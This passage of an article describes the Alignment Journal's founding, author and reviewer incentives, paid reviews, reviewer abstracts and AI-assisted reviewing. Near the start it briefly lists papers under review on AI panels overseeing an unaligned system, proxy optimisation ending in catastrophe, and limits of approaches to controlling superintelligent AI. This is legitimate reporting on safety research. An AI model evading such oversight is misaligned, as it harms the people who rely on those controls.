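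The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the Alignment Journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also supported MIRI, contributed some money, and Riedel's employer, NTT Research, gave in-kind support. A nonprofit called Principles of Intelligence hosts the journal for now.

On opening day, the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published. One builds on an earlier theorem that a sufficiently capable and general agent must contain a model of its environment, and extends it to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. Another works out when a panel of AI systems can safely approve a different system's actions even if no member of the panel is aligned. The third examines when optimising an imperfect stand-in for human values ends in catastrophe, and the last reviews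 the limitations of 23 approaches to controlling superintelligent AI. Together, the papers had three of the nine reviewers they needed.

Riedel hoped to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, but did not expect to manage that at first. As of early December, the journal is therefore too new to be judged by what it has published.

### What authors get

Authors must post a preprint under their own names, on arXiv or one of four other archives, before they submit. The preprint's date settles who was first, so a theorist does not risk losing priority while reviewers spend months on a proof. The journal certifies the result afterwards. Heesen and Bright recommended a similar order, although they wanted a paper to count as published from the day its author posted it.

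A forum post does not meet this requirement, so a forum author has to do the kind of rewriting that took Issa Rice 89 hours. In the earlier invented example, finishing a paper brought a forum author 10 more units of credit but meant giving up 30 units of other work. Publication in the journal would have to be worth more than 20 units for that author to finish the paper, or more than 40 if the journal accepted only half of such papers. Publication in a journal that is still unknown may not be worth that much.

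The editors also depart from the priority rule by accepting work that is not strictly new. The Alignment Journal's criteria are that a paper is correct, improves people's understanding of intelligent systems, and is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. A clear synthesis of fifteen years of forum posts on updateless decision theory might pass, and so might a second proof of a known theorem if it explained much more than the first. Very few people may know a result that is scattered over several posts, and explaining it again is then worth more than in the economists' argument, which treats a repeated result as worth little.

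The editors also welcome negative results, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the author can state. Someone whose project failed could therefore get a publication for explaining why. This might not have helped with MIRI's abandoned project, because Soares could not say what had gone wrong.

In Tiokhin's simulation, rewarding negative results made science less reliable, because scientists could collect the reward with small, careless studies. This danger seems smaller in mathematics, where an impossibility theorem needs a proof like any other theorem. Failed attempts at formalisation are much easier to produce, so the requirement to state a reason probably matters most for them.

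Authors give up the right to publish the work elsewhere and in return get a DOI, an identifier that helps databases find a paper and count its citations. The Alignment Journal also planned to use identifiers for researchers, which could let databases link the names Appel and "Diffractor" to one person. The founders acknowledged the drawback that authors who are wary of a new journal have to commit their work to it before they can benefit from its reviewers.

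Authors can submit an expanded version of a conference paper if it contains substantial new results or analysis. Adding proofs that the conference paper left out is not enough. This common rule prevents people from publishing the same thing twice, but it means a theorist who skipped the proofs gets no further credit for supplying them.

Prestige may come mainly from awards. The founders wanted a fairly modest standard for acceptance, so they planned to single out the best work with a few labels, such as paper of the year. They acknowledged that editors would then hand out most of the prestige through a process less transparent than acceptance and harder to appeal. Critics of the Alignment Forum made much the same complaint about its membership.

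### What reviewers get

In April the founders expected to pay between $500 and $2,000 for a review. They gave one possible schedule, with a base of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. A reviewer would get another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract, a short public assessment of an accepted paper. For a 20-page paper, this gives:

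| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, plus the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base fee | $500 | $500 |
| Quality | – | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Two reviews of the first kind and one of the second would cost $2,700. The Alignment Journal's founders thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was very reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries.

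It is unclear whether these figures still apply. The Alignment Journal confirmed on its homepage in October that it pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, but gave no amounts. The founders had always called the payments an experiment that they might change or abandon.

A fee partly compensates reviewers for time they would otherwise give away. In the earlier example, a reviewer spent ten hours on a report that saved readers thirty. A $600 fee would pay that reviewer $60 an hour, which is more likely to persuade a doctoral student to review than someone at a rich AI company.

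Under the April schedule, a reviewer of a short paper would gain more by hurrying than by being thorough. Finishing in one week instead of four adds $300, while the bonus for excellent work is $500 for a 20-page paper but less than $300 for one of fewer than ten pages. Short proofs can be very dense, so a founder who wanted careful checking might prefer to pay by difficulty.

Reviewers can also get public credit. Under the April plan, they stay anonymous while they discuss the paper with its authors, and the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. The founders worried that an anonymous reviewer could still block a good paper without being identified. The plan may also create a weaker bias toward acceptance, since a reviewer who recommends rejection gives up the public credit and any chance of the $300 for the abstract.

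Anyone can volunteer on the journal's website to review a paper, and an editor decides whether they have the expertise. This is meant to keep an advantage of forums, where people comment because a subject interests them. It also makes some rejections visible, because the journal announces each paper that passes an editor's first screening, and readers will notice if one is never published.

### What a reviewer abstract tells readers

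The Alignment Journal's founders thought that journals waste much of a reviewer's work by reducing it to a decision to accept or reject. Publishing the whole discussion would preserve that work, but they expected reviewers to be less honest in public, and few readers want to follow a long argument that the participants later settled. Their compromise is the reviewer abstract, now called a review summary, which describes the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Authors do not have to endorse it, and they can withdraw the paper if they cannot get a change they want.

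The founders tried the idea at ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in their ILIAD series. They asked reviewers for 150 to 500 words and told them to describe a paper's faults instead of just calling it weak. In his abstract for Demski's follow-up on updateless decision theory, Daniel Herrmann warns that anyone hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", and says the paper's main contribution is to clarify concepts. He also notes that the framework makes a strong assumption, that different instances of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate.

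Rif Saurous wrote another for a theoretical paper about when AI models acquire general abilities. In the paper's model, these abilities appear suddenly once a system is large enough. Saurous points out that nothing in the model learns, since it only describes the best way to divide a fixed capacity between tasks. Saurous also points out that the author does not explain why the jump is sudden.

Someone deciding whether to build on either paper would learn more from these abstracts than from a karma score or an acceptance. The abstracts are weaker evidence that the papers were checked, because neither reviewer says whether they went through the proofs or derivations line by line. The founders also chose these abstracts to show the format at its best.

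### How payment worked at ODYSSEY

The conference offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. The Alignment Journal put the cost at roughly $850 a paper, based on an average of two and a half reviews at about $300 each, plus one abstract. If every review was at least useful, an average of $300 means about half were excellent.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond to authors after the conference. The founders saw this as a possible reason to pay for the whole conversation, not just the first report. They also recognised that the conference's deadlines might explain the early promptness, and the trial had no unpaid reviewers for comparison. When they described the trial in April, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the payments.

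Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the wording of the abstracts, despite expectations that they would quarrel. This is encouraging, but authors may mind criticism more when they hope the journal will help them get a job.

### Prestige, information and the risks

When the journal opened, MacKinlay and colleagues discussed "prestige and information externalities" in their account of how it was meant to work. An externality is an effect of a decision on people other than the person who makes it. Information externalities are easier to see, since a good review helps many readers besides the reviewer. The journal tries to correct for this by paying the reviewer and publishing a summary.

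Prestige can have the same property. A well-known theorist who sends a strong paper to a new journal raises the standing of everyone else who publishes there, but takes a risk, because nobody yet knows how much a publication there will count. Each author therefore has some reason to wait for others to go first. Christiano and a Fields medallist are on the advisory board, which may shorten the wait by giving the journal some standing before it has published anything.

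The founders admitted from the start that the journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck". They cannot easily adopt Shimi's remedy of keeping publication separate from jobs and funding, because they want to reward authors. Instead, they promised to publish figures on turnaround times and reviewers' workload, and to continue the journal only if the field found it useful.

Paying reviewers brings risks. Those listed in the Alignment Journal's plans include disputes over whether a review was excellent, editors favouring their friends, and outsiders seeing the fees as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the best reviewers cannot accept a fee, including most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and many foreign students. The journal planned to let them direct the money to charity, which the founders conceded is a much weaker incentive.

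Conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid in such a small field. Kosoy is an editor and also one of the few people who could judge a difficult paper on infra-Bayesianism. If such a paper came from Kosoy's own group, the journal would have to find someone else who understood it. The rules on such conflicts were still undecided in April.

One reader also asked what the journal would do if AI companies offered it money and expected it to publish more of the work they favour. Riedel thought corporate money was not worth the added risk of bias, but did not rule out donations from individual employees.

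Another reader wanted the journal to accept very speculative philosophy, arguing that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical. Riedel was sympathetic but cautious, saying that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". The editors have since included moral philosophy in the journal's scope, but they ask that conceptual arguments be precise enough to be wrong.

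This exchange somewhat supports Wei Dai's worry that new institutions drift towards academic habits. The journal can only pass on prestige if academics respect it, and even before it opened, that was a reason to be wary of some work that alignment theorists might consider important. But much of the work the journal invites, such as failed formalisations, would be hard to publish at an ordinary conference.

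### When AI systems do the research

Dasgupta and David argue that credit motivates researchers whose effort funders cannot observe. A language model has no career, and whoever runs it can see how much computing time it has used. That person or company decides whether to publish, and may want credit, profit or secrecy. Credit therefore still affects what gets published, but it no longer motivates the research itself when a language model does the research.

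AI systems can do some kinds of alignment research better than others. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments from conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI systems, and that agents will probably soon be able to find out which training methods raise a model's score on an alignment benchmark. People can compare methods by score once they agree on a benchmark.

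Theory usually lacks such a measure, and Cotton-Barratt counts designing one as conceptual work, although researchers now do it alongside their experiments. If that is right, the journal's subject is among the harder parts of alignment research to automate safely, because people will struggle to judge the quality of the output. The low agreement among experts in *TASTE* also suggests this.

Somebody has to find the work that deserves attention, even if it is only a small part of the output. Suppose AI systems helped people write 1,000 plausible theory papers a year, and each needed three reviewers for ten hours apiece. Reviewing them would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 people working full time. The journal's founders think nobody should spend more than a quarter of their working hours on reviewing, so it would take about 67 researchers, roughly as many as Resolution hopes to employ. At $3,000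 a paper, the fees would come to $3 million a year. A rich funder could afford that, but might not find 67 people with the right expertise.

In a survey cited by the Alignment Journal, 75 per cent of editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept. The journal is building a tool that uses language models to suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields. Bad suggestions do little harm, because an editor can ignore them.

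AI systems can also do some of the reviewing. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review for its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review, for less than a dollar a paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the biggest leads was in detecting technical errors. But the AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and 49 per cent of reviewers said the AI had missed things a human would catch. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation. The survey recorded opinions about the reviews and did not count the errors they found.

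At ICLR in 2025, an AI system commented privately on more than 20,000 human reviews, pointing out vague criticisms and questions already answered in the paper. About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and people who compared the versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time. The Alignment Journal hopes to try something similar, with an editor checking the comments first.

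Its editors are also interested in a proposal by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu, who argue that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that judging a dispute between author and reviewer is easier still. An AI system that could not review a long proof might still be able to tell who was right once a reviewer had questioned a particular line. This would help settle objections, but it would not catch a false lemma that nobody had noticed.

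For now, the Alignment Journal is prioritizing a tool that finds mistakes an editor can quickly confirm before reviewers see the paper. If the tool proves accurate, the journal may send flagged papers back to their authors, who would have to confirm that they had considered the problems and fixed any real ones. That would shift some of the checking from reviewers to authors, and submitting careless papers in bulk would take a little more effort.

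The journal lets reviewers use AI systems too, because it could not stop them. A specialised service can produce a report on a paper for about $30, so a reviewer might lightly edit one and still collect several hundred dollars for a standard review. The editors plan to rely on reviewers' reputations and track records, and to show reviewers the journal's own AI report only after they have submitted their reviews. An editor who compared the two reports could catch a crude copy, but would find it much harder to tell whether the reviewer had checked the proof.
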